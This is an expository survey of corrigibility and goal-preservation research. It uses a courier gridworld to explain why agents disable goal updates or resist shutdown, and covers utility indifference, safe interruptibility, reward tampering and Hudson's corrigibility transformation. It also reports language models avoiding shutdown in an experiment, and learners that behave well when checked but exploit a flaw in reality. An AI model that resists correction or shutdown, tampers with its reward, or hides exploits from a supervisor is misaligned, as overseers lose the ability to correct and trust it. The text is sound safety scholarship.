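The difference shows in a variant of the example in which the courier may receive a new goal instead of being halted. A garage replaces the stopped state, and the courier can go to the depot or the garage from either corridor. It starts with the delivery goal, which gives a reward of 10 for delivery. If it takes the direct route, it has probability p of receiving a new goal when it enters the corridor. The new goal rewards only reaching the garage. The garage forwards a parcel with probability f, and a forwarded parcel counts as delivered at once, so reaching the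 garage has an expected reward of 10f under the delivery goal. Going through the switch room disables goal updates.

Suppose p = 0.5 and f = 0. If the designer installs the garage goal before the run, the courier goes direct to the garage. If the update comes as a surprise, the courier plans as though p were 0 and goes direct, expecting 9 but getting 4.5 on average. If the courier foresees the update, it expects 4.5 from going direct and 8.1 from the detour to the switch, so it takes the detour.

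### Goals as part of the state

In the same corridor, the courier goes to the depot if it has the delivery goal and to the garage if it has the garage goal. Predicting what happens next requires knowing the goal, so Hudson makes it part of the state. He writes s_G for a state in which the agent has goal G. With six places and two goals, there are now twelve states.

A policy π then covers all the goals. In each state it gives the action of an agent that has the goal in that state. The value V_G^π(s) is the expected discounted reward under G, even if the agent loses G along the way and somebody else's aims, so to speak, steer it from then on. The policy π* is optimal if, for every goal G and every state s_G, it chooses only actions that maximise

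Q_G(s_G, a) = expected next reward under G + γ × expected V_G^π\* of the next state,

where γ is the discount rate of G and the next state may contain a different goal. Rewards always count according to G, but after an update the actions come from the policy for the new goal. Hudson describes this as an equilibrium, because the policy for each goal has to be optimal given the policies for all the others. The goals are like players in a game who take turns controlling the same body. If there are finitely many states and actions and the policies may randomise, at least one equilibrium exists, by a standard result about discounted games.

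With the garage goal, an updated courier in the corridor goes to the garage. Under the delivery goal, the corridor is therefore worth 10f after an update and 10 without one.

How the agent breaks ties doesn't affect the values when there is a single goal, but it can when there are several. Suppose the new goal gives the same reward for reaching the depot as for reaching the garage, so the updated courier may go to either. At f = 0 and p = 0.5, going direct is worth 9 under the delivery goal if the updated courier would choose the depot, and 4.5 if it would choose the garage. Both choices give equilibria, but with different optimal actions at Start.

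A finite model also needs a finite list of possible goals. Hudson allows every reward function in some set, combined with every discount rate from 0 up to 1, which gives infinitely many states. No list can include every reward function on its own states, because the states themselves contain reward functions. If the list has n goals and there are six places, there are 6n states. Even if each state can only have a reward of 0 or 1, there are 2⁶ⁿ possible reward functions, which is always more than n. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the same obstacle for agents that choose their own next policy. There are more policies than names for policies, so the agent cannot select the policies that have no name.

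The modeller can avoid this by listing a few labels, such as "delivery" and "garage", and stating the rewards for each. This is simplest when the goals are *basic*, Hudson's term for goals whose rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. Both of the courier's goals are basic.

### When it pays to prevent an update

Under the delivery goal, the two actions at Start are worth

Q(Start, direct) = γ × [(1 − p) × 10 + p × 10f] = 10γ × [1 − p(1 − f)]

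Q(Start, switch) = 10γ².

The courier should therefore take the switch exactly when

p(1 − f) > 1 − γ.

The left side is the share of the delivery's value that the courier expects to lose because of the update, and the right side is the share it loses because of the delay. The values at γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5 are as follows.

| f | Q(Start, direct) | Q(Start, switch) | Optimal at Start |
|---|---|---|---|
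| 0 | 4.5 | 8.1 | switch |
| 0.5 | 6.75 | 8.1 | switch |
| 0.8 | 8.1 | 8.1 | both |
| 0.9 | 8.55 | 8.1 | direct |
| 1 | 9 | 8.1 | direct |

When f = 0, the condition is p > 1 − γ, the same as for a courier that might halt, because a courier that takes its parcel to a useless garage is no better under the delivery goal than one that has stopped. Hudson likewise treats shutdown as a kind of goal update.

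At f = 1 the courier loses nothing under the old goal if the update happens, so it has no reason to spend time preventing the update. This can be the case even if the two goals are quite different, as when the garage forwards every parcel. It is also the case if the update only adds potential shaping to the old rewards and the courier breaks any ties as before, since its behavior then stays the same.

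Hudson writes that almost any goal gives an agent an incentive to preserve it. This is true if preventing an update to the goal loses no reward, because any positive expected loss from the update, p(1 − f), is then enough to justify preventing it. Otherwise, the expected loss must exceed the reward lost through prevention. At γ = 0.9, the courier should accept even a certain update if f is above 0.9. More patient couriers should prevent updates with smaller expected losses, and at γ = 0.99 a loss of just over 1% is enough.

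In the example so far, f cannot be above 1, so the courier cannot gain from the change. If the garage were worth more than 10 under the delivery goal, the courier would go there without any update. An agent that keeps its goal can copy whatever the updated agent would have done, provided that the goals are basic and the update changes only the goal. For f to exceed 1, something besides the goal has to change. Hudson mentions updates that also affect the agent's capabilities. Other people may also treat the agent differently once its goal has changed.

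Suppose a guard opens a gate only to couriers with a particular new goal. That goal makes them deliver behind the gate, and such a delivery is worth 15 under the old goal. Then f = 1.5, and at p = 0.5 the direct route is worth 11.25. If the courier can also take one extra step to visit an office that installs the new goal for certain, that route is worth 0.81 × 15 = 12.15, so the courier should go to the office and have its goal changed.

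This is *goal tampering* in Hudson's sense. The test is to cap the value of every outcome with a changed goal at the value of the same outcome with the old goal, and check whether the optimal actions change. Here they do, because with the cap the office is worth 8.1 and the direct route 9, so the courier switches to the direct route. Without an office, the courier would go direct with or without the cap. An f above 1 therefore isn't enough for goal tampering, since the agent also needs an action that it would take only because it changes the goal.

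### Which reward function judges the future

So far the courier has judged the future by its present reward function and has correctly predicted what it will do after an update. Agents can also work in other ways. Everitt, Filan and their co-authors distinguish three:

- a *realistic* agent uses its present reward function and takes into account that its behaviour will change;
- a *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by whichever reward function it will have at that time;
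- an *ignorant* agent uses its present reward function and plans as though its behaviour would never change.

Suppose that f = 0, p = 0.5 and the garage goal gives a reward of 20 for reaching the garage. As before, the agent can visit an office, which adds one step and guarantees that the new goal is installed.

| Agent | Direct | Switch | Office | What it does about the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
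| realistic | 4.5 | **8.1** | 0 | prevents it |
| hedonistic | 13.5 | 8.1 | **16.2** | brings it about |
| ignorant | **9** | 8.1 | 8.1 | neither |

The ignorant courier takes the direct route only to save time. The hedonistic courier likes the update because the new goal gives more reward. If reaching the garage gave only 5, the hedonistic courier would value the direct route at 6.75 and the office at 4.05, so it would take the direct route and keep its old goal.

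Everitt and colleagues prove more general results for agents that can rewrite themselves at any step, with rewards between 0 and 1. Adopting a reward function that always gives 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own reward to 1 permanently, after which it has no reason to play well. An ignorant agent gets the same value whether or not it rewrites itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

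A realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. If it chose a successor that acted worse under the present reward function after some possible observation, its expected value would fall, and it can avoid this loss by not modifying itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version of this result, for an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases value. Everitt and colleagues show that this restriction is unnecessary, because even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily chooses successors that act optimally in every situation it actually reaches.

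The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do and can refuse it without losing anything. The courier's update comes from outside, and preventing it takes a step, so a realistic courier sometimes lets it happen.

Protecting a reward function is good only if the function is right. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward function the designer intended from the one in the machine. Reward function tampering means influencing the machine's function in a way that breaks the conditions under which the designer expected the two to match. Avoiding a correction therefore counts as tampering, just as rewriting the function does. An ordinary Markov decision process doesn't contain enough information to identify tampering, because it doesn't specify which part of the environment is the reward function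 or what the conditions are.

One example is a gridworld where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The function is corrected when the agent walks past the user. The agent can also step on two tiles that flip the sign of the reward for rocks and for diamonds.

| Agent | What the optimal agent does |
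|---|---|
| judges by the function then in force | makes both rewards positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| judges by its present function and foresees changes | avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| judges by its present function and ignores changes | lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |

Here the agent that ignores changes does what the designer wanted, while the agent that foresees them protects a mistaken reward function. If the original function were right and the danger were an accidental change, the agent that foresees changes would be the one doing what the designer wanted. Ignoring changes can also make an agent act inconsistently, for instance by moving rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out after an update.

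The claim that a foresighted agent wants only to preserve its reward function depends on three assumptions: the function has no direct effect on the rest of the world, carries no information about it, and is not itself something the agent gets reward for. The example of the guard at the gate violates the first assumption. A more realistic example is an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

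### Long horizons and influence over rewards

The rewards may also come from a person whose preferences change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add the person's state of mind to the process. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state of mind to another. They argue that training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time means scoring each step by the user's preferences at that moment, which is the same rule as the hedonistic courier's.

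In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure has a reward of −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure has a reward of 100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the optimal policy is to keep showing them to him.

Their Theorem 1 gives a general condition for finite, deterministic processes with two reward functions, where an action available in some reachable state permanently replaces the original function with the other. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the replacement than any policy could earn without ever making it, then every optimal policy makes the replacement when the horizon is long enough.

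As with Blackwell optimality, a higher average reward eventually outweighs any one-time loss. Suppose the system can earn 5 per step without influence, or lose 100 on the first step and earn 6 per step afterwards with influence. Over a horizon of H steps, influence is better when 6(H − 1) − 100 > 5H, which means H > 106. The same arithmetic applies to Bob, although his case doesn't quite fit the theorem because he goes back to how he was when the system leaves him alone.

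Both calculations add rewards as if the two reward functions shared a scale. Dividing all the conspiracy theorist's rewards by 100 would mean that converting Bob took much longer to increase the total reward, even though neither version of Bob would want anything different. The theorem gives the conditions under which a system that adds rewards this way will influence people, but it doesn't establish whether the person is better off.

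It also doesn't show that short horizons are safe. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system chooses clickbait if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it looks further. They note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon rules out influence that takes too many steps or brings reward too late, but it also makes the system ignore long-term harm.

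A system that judges everything by a person's initial preferences can still interfere with how those preferences develop. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system should, by that standard, keep him one and pull him back whenever he changes his mind. It may also change someone's preferences in the course of satisfying them. Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises reward by his initial preferences makes him a poet anyway and keeps him at it. The change in his preferences is a by-product that the system doesn't need, like the light in the courier's switch room.

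Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either can lead to undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often permits no policy except doing nothing. Including the person's state of mind in the state makes it possible to predict the influence, but deciding which of the person's reward functions should count still requires a value judgment.

### What learning algorithms do when someone overrides them

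Whether a learning program accounts for future interference can depend on a detail of its update rule. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study processes in which the action taken may differ from the one the policy chose, for example because a supervisor steps in. The goal stays the same, but the planning problem is similar to the one with a changing reward function, since the agent may or may not account for something other than its own policy controlling a later step.

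In this version of the earlier courier example with a single depot, a supervisor in the corridor replaces "go on" with "halt" with probability p = 0.5. The three objectives below have the same optimal policies in ordinary processes, but not in this example.

*Reward maximisation* selects the policy with the highest actual return. The direct route has a return of 4.5 and the detour 8.1, so the courier takes the switch.

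*Bellman optimality* sets the value of each state to the value of its best action. In the corridor, the best action is "go on", which is worth 10 if it happens. The equation doesn't include the supervisor, so the direct route is worth 9 and the courier takes it.

The *policy value* approach is to find a policy that always picks the best action according to its own action-values. This requires defining the next action as either the one the policy chose or the one that took place. The first definition gives the same result as Bellman optimality. Under the second, the corridor is worth 5 and the courier takes the switch.

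Q-learning is a standard algorithm for reaching Bellman optimality. It estimates the value of each action from the reward that follows plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. When the supervisor steps in, the program records the bad result under "halt", the action that took place, so its estimate for "go on" stays at 10. Sarsa, also a standard algorithm, uses the value of the next action instead of the value of the best action. Langlois and Everitt call it *virtual* Sarsa if the next action comes from the policy and *empirical* Sarsa if it is the action that took place.

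Q-learning and virtual Sarsa provably converge to the values for a world without overrides if the program keeps trying every action in every state. Virtual Sarsa's policy must also settle on the best actions. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but they may have none. In one counterexample, the supervisor replaces an action only if the policy chooses it with certainty, so no policy is best by its own action-values.

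One of Langlois and Everitt's experiments gives the program a choice between doing a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either. Before the program acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. There is a 10% chance that the program ends up in the place it didn't choose. The expected rewards in the last column follow from these numbers. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time.

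| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies, which search directly for policies with a high return, found policies that behave well in the simulation so that they can exploit the flaw in reality. A program that completed the task in both places without exploiting the flaw would get 1.8. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

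In another test, the program could disable an off switch on its way to a target. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa didn't. In a test with a bottle of whisky that earns a small reward but makes later moves erratic, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky and the other two avoided it. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone because they ignored every kind of interference, including the kind they should have avoided.

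A designer can sometimes choose which kind a program ignores. In the original courier example, the risk of halting is part of the transition probabilities, so Q-learning would learn about it and take the switch. Q-learning ignores the risk only when the halt counts as replacing its action.

### Objections to goal preservation

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system keeps pursuing it. The courier's condition p(1 − f) > 1 − γ supports a limited version of this argument, since it requires a realistic agent, a loss from the update, and a way to prevent the update that gives up little enough reward.

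*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it themselves. The agent has consistent preferences, predicts its own later choices, and cares about interfering with the button only for its results. It prevents the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and presses the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press. The courier shows the same pattern when interference carries no penalty, with f below 1 in one case and above 1 in the other.

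Thorstad disputes that such results make it hard to build a competent agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe, though he doesn't deny that some agents will resist shutdown in some situations. As with power-seeking, he points out that agents may also care about what people want. Such an agent's reward function would penalise interfering with a button after someone has asked it to shut down. At p = 0.5 and f = 0, a penalty above 3.6 for choosing the switch makes the courier go direct. The condition for the courier excluded such penalties by assuming that the switch itself has no reward, so the objection is about which reward functions real agents will have.

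He also argues that people who urgently ask a machine to stop probably have a reason, so the machine should treat the request as evidence that its plans are riskier than it thought. Suppose the courier learns from the request that one of two doors to the depot is unsafe, that a parcel taken through it is lost, and that only an updated courier would know which door it is. Without the update, the courier has to guess, so the corridor is worth 5. With the update, it is worth 10, so f = 2. At p = 0.5, the direct route is worth 6.75 and the detour 4.05, so the courier has no reason to prevent the update.

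But the evidence doesn't always have this effect. If the request revealed which door was unsafe, the courier could use the other one and keep its goal, and f would be at most 1 again. The courier must also already care about the loss it is warned about. Hudson makes a similar point about a well-known model in which a machine accepts shutdown because it is uncertain what people want. That result depends on the machine already trying to give people what they want, which is hard to achieve.

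Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence about catastrophic situations, since it tested a single harmless task and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. The results also don't show that the models were protecting their goals, since they may simply have been finishing the task they were given.

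Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the argument for goal preservation itself. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation appeals only to means-rationality. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has, because it can pursue the goal while it has it, and once it gives the goal up, means-rationality no longer requires it to do anything for that goal.

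Under the equilibrium definition, too, a courier that has the garage goal makes no mistake by going to the garage, because its policy only has to be optimal for its current goal. At Start, however, the courier still has the delivery goal. With p = 0.5 and f = 0, going direct is worth 4.5 under that goal and the other action is worth 8.1, so a courier that goes direct chooses the worse means to the goal it still has. The same is true if the action includes accepting or refusing the update, since the courier makes that decision before the new goal takes effect.

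This reply depends on two features of the model. First, the delivery goal rewards later deliveries even if the courier no longer has that goal when they happen. Limiting the reward to deliveries made while the courier still has the goal would not help the objection, because an update would then leave nothing of value under the old goal (the case f = 0). Second, the agent gives up its goal only through actions that it evaluates beforehand. If a goal fades without any choice that leads to this, there is no action for the old goal to rule out, and the timing objection stands.

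The model also doesn't show that every rational agent must be realistic. An ignorant courier maximises its own estimate of value without error, yet its actions still lead to the update. One can call the courier irrational because it mispredicts its own future, but that criticism applies to its beliefs rather than its choice of means.

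## Goals that keep the same base actions and accept changes

A designer may discover that the courier has the wrong goal after it has started work. Until an update comes, the courier should choose the same base actions as it would if updates were impossible, and it should accept the update when it comes. At p = 0.5 and f = 0, where the garage never forwards a parcel, the courier should take the direct route and accept the garage goal if the signal arrives. But it values the direct route at 4.5 and the detour at 8.1, so it goes to the switch room and disables updates.

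Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. They study the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and look for a utility function that gives an agent reason to

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- do nothing to prevent a press;
- do nothing to cause a press;
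- build other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

They knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

### Forbidding refusal and rewarding acceptance

Suppose that the courier can also refuse an update without penalty when the signal arrives, and that the office that installs the garage goal is one step from Start. The table gives the value of each option under the delivery goal and under three attempts to improve that goal.

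| Rule | Direct, accept | Direct, refuse | Switch | Office, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivery goal alone | 4.5 | **9** | 8.1 | 0 |
| refusal forbidden | 4.5 | – | **8.1** | 0 |
| refusal costs 1 | 4.5 | 8 | **8.1** | 0 |
| reward of 20 for an accepted update | 14.5 | 9 | 8.1 | **20** |

The agent in Hudson's gridworld faces the same choices. By default, it walks straight to the target and refuses shutdown. If it can't refuse, it first presses the button that disables the requests. If it gets a large reward for shutting down, it steps back onto the tile until a request comes.

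Changing the size of the penalty for refusal doesn't help, because it affects neither of the values the courier compares, which are 4.5 for accepting on the direct route and 8.1 for the switch. A reward b for an accepted update raises the value of going direct and accepting to 4.5 + 0.5b. This exceeds the value of refusing, 9, only when b is above 9, and in that case the office has a higher value still, b.

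Forbidding refusal and rewarding acceptance together can work. With b between 7.2 and 9, a courier that can't refuse goes direct and has no reason to visit the office. The range is this wide only because the detour reduces the courier's return by 0.9. If blocking the signal reduced it by 0.01, b would have to lie between 8.98 and 9.

Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the reward for shutting down is low enough, an agent will give up some reward to make a press of its shutdown button less likely. If it is high enough, the agent will give up some reward to make a press more likely. In that case, an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

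A designer could also penalise the switch itself. Hudson accepts that this would work in the gridworld, but points out that in a richer environment nobody can list every way to block a signal, and the agent may notice some that people missed. Soares and colleagues object that the agent still has a reason to search for a method the penalties don't cover. They would rather not build a system that runs this search, even if they expected it to find nothing.

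### Paying the agent exactly what it loses

At b = 9, the courier does equally well with or without an update, so it has no reason to prevent or cause one. This is the idea of *utility indifference*. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong considers making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

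In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives its normal utility if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives its shutdown utility plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

correction(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a].

For the courier on the direct route, the correction is 9 − 0 = 9. The route is then worth 9 whether or not the update comes, which is more than the detour's 8.1. In general, the agent chooses its first action as if it were sure nobody would press the button, and it shuts down if somebody does.

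This gives the agent a reason to press the button itself. Suppose the normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

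The correction also removes any reason to keep other machines under control. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines and can save a moment by leaving out the code that makes them halt on command. Machines that don't halt lower the shutdown utility by, say, 1,000. The correction subtracts the expected shutdown utility, so the correction rises by 1,000 and cancels the loss. The agent therefore leaves out the code, however little time that saves. Soares and colleagues think that replacing the conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem with the coin, but that the problem with the machines is harder because the correction itself causes it.

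The effect of the compensation also depends on when the designer calculates it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent whose compensation for shutting down equals what it would expect to receive once it has reached the state with the button. This agent may still have reason to avoid that state, and may even gain slightly by taking the button apart and using the parts for something else.

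*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) claims to meet all five conditions. Its example is an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby for an earlier or a later press. A press halves what the factory can earn, so the agent lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect.

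If electric cars earn 2 after the press, the factory earns 20 per step either way, and in Holtman's simulation the agent stops lobbying. If they earn 1.5, the agent lobbies for a later press, and if they earn 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier one. People can't wait until the press to choose the balancing amount, because the agent would then lobby over that choice. In Holtman's design, which builds on Armstrong's work, the agent calculates the amount itself at the press.

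The proofs exclude "hostile" universes, which contain forces strong enough to break the safety features. Holtman also acknowledges that an agent can satisfy all the conditions and still be less corrigible than one would like. Holtman's later paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), claims only that its safety layer "partly or fully suppresses" the incentive to control changes to the utility function.

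### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Another approach leaves the rewards alone and changes what the agent learns from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these interventions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

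Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state s, the agent follows

θI(s) × interruption policy + (1 − θI(s)) × own policy,

where I(s) is the chance that a signal calls for an interruption and θ is the chance that the agent then obeys it. The agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still approaches the one that would be optimal if no interruption ever happened again. During learning θ has to stay below 1, because constant interruptions could stop the agent from exploring, but it must approach 1 over time.

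A process with two states shows how an agent can fail this test. At γ = 0.5, an agent can stay in the first state for 0.9 per step, or move to the second state and earn 1 per step. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. But in the second state, an interruption forces the agent to take an action that earns nothing. Once θ is at least 0.5, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that learns the value of its interrupted behaviour stays in the first state, where it isn't interrupted.

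Sarsa fails in this way, while Q-learning is safely interruptible if it keeps exploring, for the reason Langlois and Everitt's experiments illustrate. Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. It should learn from an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every algorithm has such a repair. They also exclude scheduled interruptions, because a robot that someone switches off at two every night should account for this and finish its work in time.

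Hudson notes that safe interruptibility is a property of policies, whereas a designer who chooses rewards needs a property of goals. The approach also needs states that contain neither the agent nor the shutdown signals. Hudson says Holtman's 2020 proposal has a similar problem, but doesn't discuss Holtman's earlier paper, whose model includes the agent in the state of the world. So Hudson doesn't answer Holtman's proofs when claiming in the abstract that no earlier work specifies goals that are both corrigible and competitive.

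Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time, and so no reason to prolong their own operation. Thorstad points out that this can greatly reduce performance. In one example, a game lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more, enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary learning agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained in Thornley's way chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and would do the same if the long game offered a thousand coins.

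### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that the agent would keep it through updates would not change which actions are optimal, whichever set of future states the guarantee covers. The guarantee applies to every update that arrives by a *designated channel*, a route that the designer has chosen for updates.

The delivery goal fails this test because the courier should go direct with the guarantee but take the detour without it. The option to refuse isn't enough to make the goal corrigible, because the guarantee still changes the set of optimal actions. Going direct and refusing is the only optimal action without the guarantee, but accepting is just as good with it.

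The *corrigibility transformation* turns a goal G into a new goal in four steps.

1. Give the agent a free choice between accepting and refusing updates. Every base action a then comes in two versions, a₁ with acceptance and a₀ with refusal. Refusing costs nothing, so an agent with the goal G no longer has reason to pay for any other way to prevent an update.
2. Set the discount rate to 0 and use the old action-values as rewards, which turns the instrumental reason for refusing into a terminal one.
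3. Give both versions of each base action the old value of the refusing version. The agent is now indifferent between accepting and refusing.
4. Add a bonus δ, which can be any positive number, for accepting.

The new reward for taking base action a in state s is therefore

Q_G(s, a₀) + δ if the agent accepts, and Q_G(s, a₀) if it refuses.

These are the courier's values at Start after each step, with p = 0.5 and f = 0.

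| Action | 1. Free refusal | 2. Myopic | 3. Value under refusal | 4. Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct, accept | 4.5 | 4.5 | **9** | **9 + δ** |
| direct, refuse | **9** | **9** | **9** | 9 |
| switch, accept | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 + δ |
| switch, refuse | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The courier now goes direct and accepts the update. The bonus doesn't make the courier seek updates, because the courier gets δ for choosing to accept, whether or not a signal comes. Going to the office and then delivering is worth 8.1 if the courier refuses the update there, so going to the office scores 8.1 + δ, which is less than going direct scores.

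Calculating the old action-values requires assuming that the agent will also refuse later updates. If the signal could come one step later and we assumed that the courier would accept it then, the direct route would again look worse than the detour. Hudson therefore calculates Q_G as though an agent with the original goal would make all the later decisions.

The rule also removes the reason to build the arm that presses the button after tails. If the agent refuses to shut down, a press changes nothing, so its normal utility is 5 on average with or without the arm. Utility indifference fails here because it uses the agent's expected normal utility given that the button isn't pressed. If the agent has built the arm, no press means that the coin landed heads, which gives higher normal utility than tails.

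The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any change the action makes to the agent's goal, or to whatever calculates the reward, comes too late to affect that reward. Hudson proves that this prevents goal tampering, even if the agent has learned a reward function that matches the intended one only while the agent's goal stays the same.

### What the theorems guarantee

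Hudson proves in Theorem 3.1 that the transformation makes every basic goal corrigible, and that for any optimal policy for G, the new goal has an optimal policy with the same base actions. Until the first update signal arrives, the two policies have the same expected return under G.

The goal has to be basic, so its rewards can't depend on which goal the agent has. If the courier also got a reward at every step for having the delivery goal, it would lose this reward in the transformation, and its action-values could change.

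The second part of the theorem also requires Condition 1, roughly that the same action in the same surroundings has the same effects whatever the agent's goal, with some difference allowed in how likely the agent is to keep its goal. The guard at the gate in the earlier example would violate this condition. Hudson expects violations to favour the transformed goal in practice, because people are probably more willing to cooperate with a corrigible agent.

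Without the option to refuse, the courier took the detour, for a return of 8.1. Now it goes direct, for a return of 9 if no update comes. An update comes half the time, and a courier that accepts it delivers nothing, so its expected return under the delivery goal is 4.5. The claim that corrigibility does not reduce performance applies only until a signal arrives.

The definition of corrigibility doesn't require an agent to accept updates. A myopic goal with a bonus for *refusing* would also pass the test, because a guarantee that the goal will persist wouldn't change its optimal actions. The definition rules out accepting or refusing an update because of its effects, and the bonus δ makes the agent accept.

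Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal leads to better performance than the transformed goal. Performance here means how well the agent's actions serve G in a world where the agent is certain to keep its goal through every designated update. Under the transformed goal, the optimal base actions are the ones that are best for G in that world, so no other goal can do better there. A corrigible goal has the same optimal actions with or without that certainty, so its optimal actions in the real world can't perform better than those of the transformed goal.

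The measure does not account for how soon an update is likely to come. If a designer expects to replace the goal after a few steps, a goal whose rewards come early may yield more before the replacement. Hudson regards this as an incidental effect of steeper discounting, since such a goal would do worse if the update never came.

Shutdown may have to take effect in the middle of an action, for example when the courier is halfway down the corridor. Hudson calls a goal *interruptible* if it is corrigible and the possibility of such an override doesn't change the optimal actions either. The transformed goal is interruptible because its reward doesn't depend on what happens after the choice. If the agent has enough ways to make an override more or less likely, an interruptible goal must be myopic, with a reward that depends only on the state and the action.

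### Where the transformation can fail

The transformed courier has no reason to accept a lower score to block updates, but it may still block them if doing so leaves its score unchanged. If the direct route ran past the switch, the courier would score 9 + δ whether or not it turned the switch. Hudson therefore advises designers to make sure that disrupting the update channel always lowers the agent's score at least slightly.

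A side benefit is worse than a tie because it makes the courier prefer the detour. Suppose again that the switch room gives a reward of 2. The detour then scores 10.1 + δ, against 9 + δ for the direct route, so the courier goes to the switch room and disables updates along the way. It goes there for the reward and not to protect its goal, but the designer still can't correct it. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and suggests combining the transformation with incentives to act cautiously.

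Some updates are good for the old goal, such as one that also improves the agent's abilities. For these, Hudson suggests taking the old goal's values for accepting and refusing the update, and using the higher one as the reward for both versions. With the guard, where f = 1.5, the direct route would then score 11.25 + δ and the office 12.15 + δ, so the courier would go to the office to have its goal changed. This passes the formal test for goal tampering, since the reward doesn't depend on the next state, but the courier now has the old goal's reason for seeking the update.

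The transformation also needs good estimates of what would happen if the agent refused updates, even though the finished agent should always accept them. For large problems, Hudson proposes training a *critic*, a part of the neural network that predicts returns. Accepting and refusing have the same results when no signal comes, so the critic can learn about both from most steps. Early in training, an action that accepts updates can let them through only some of the time, so that the training data also includes what happens without them.

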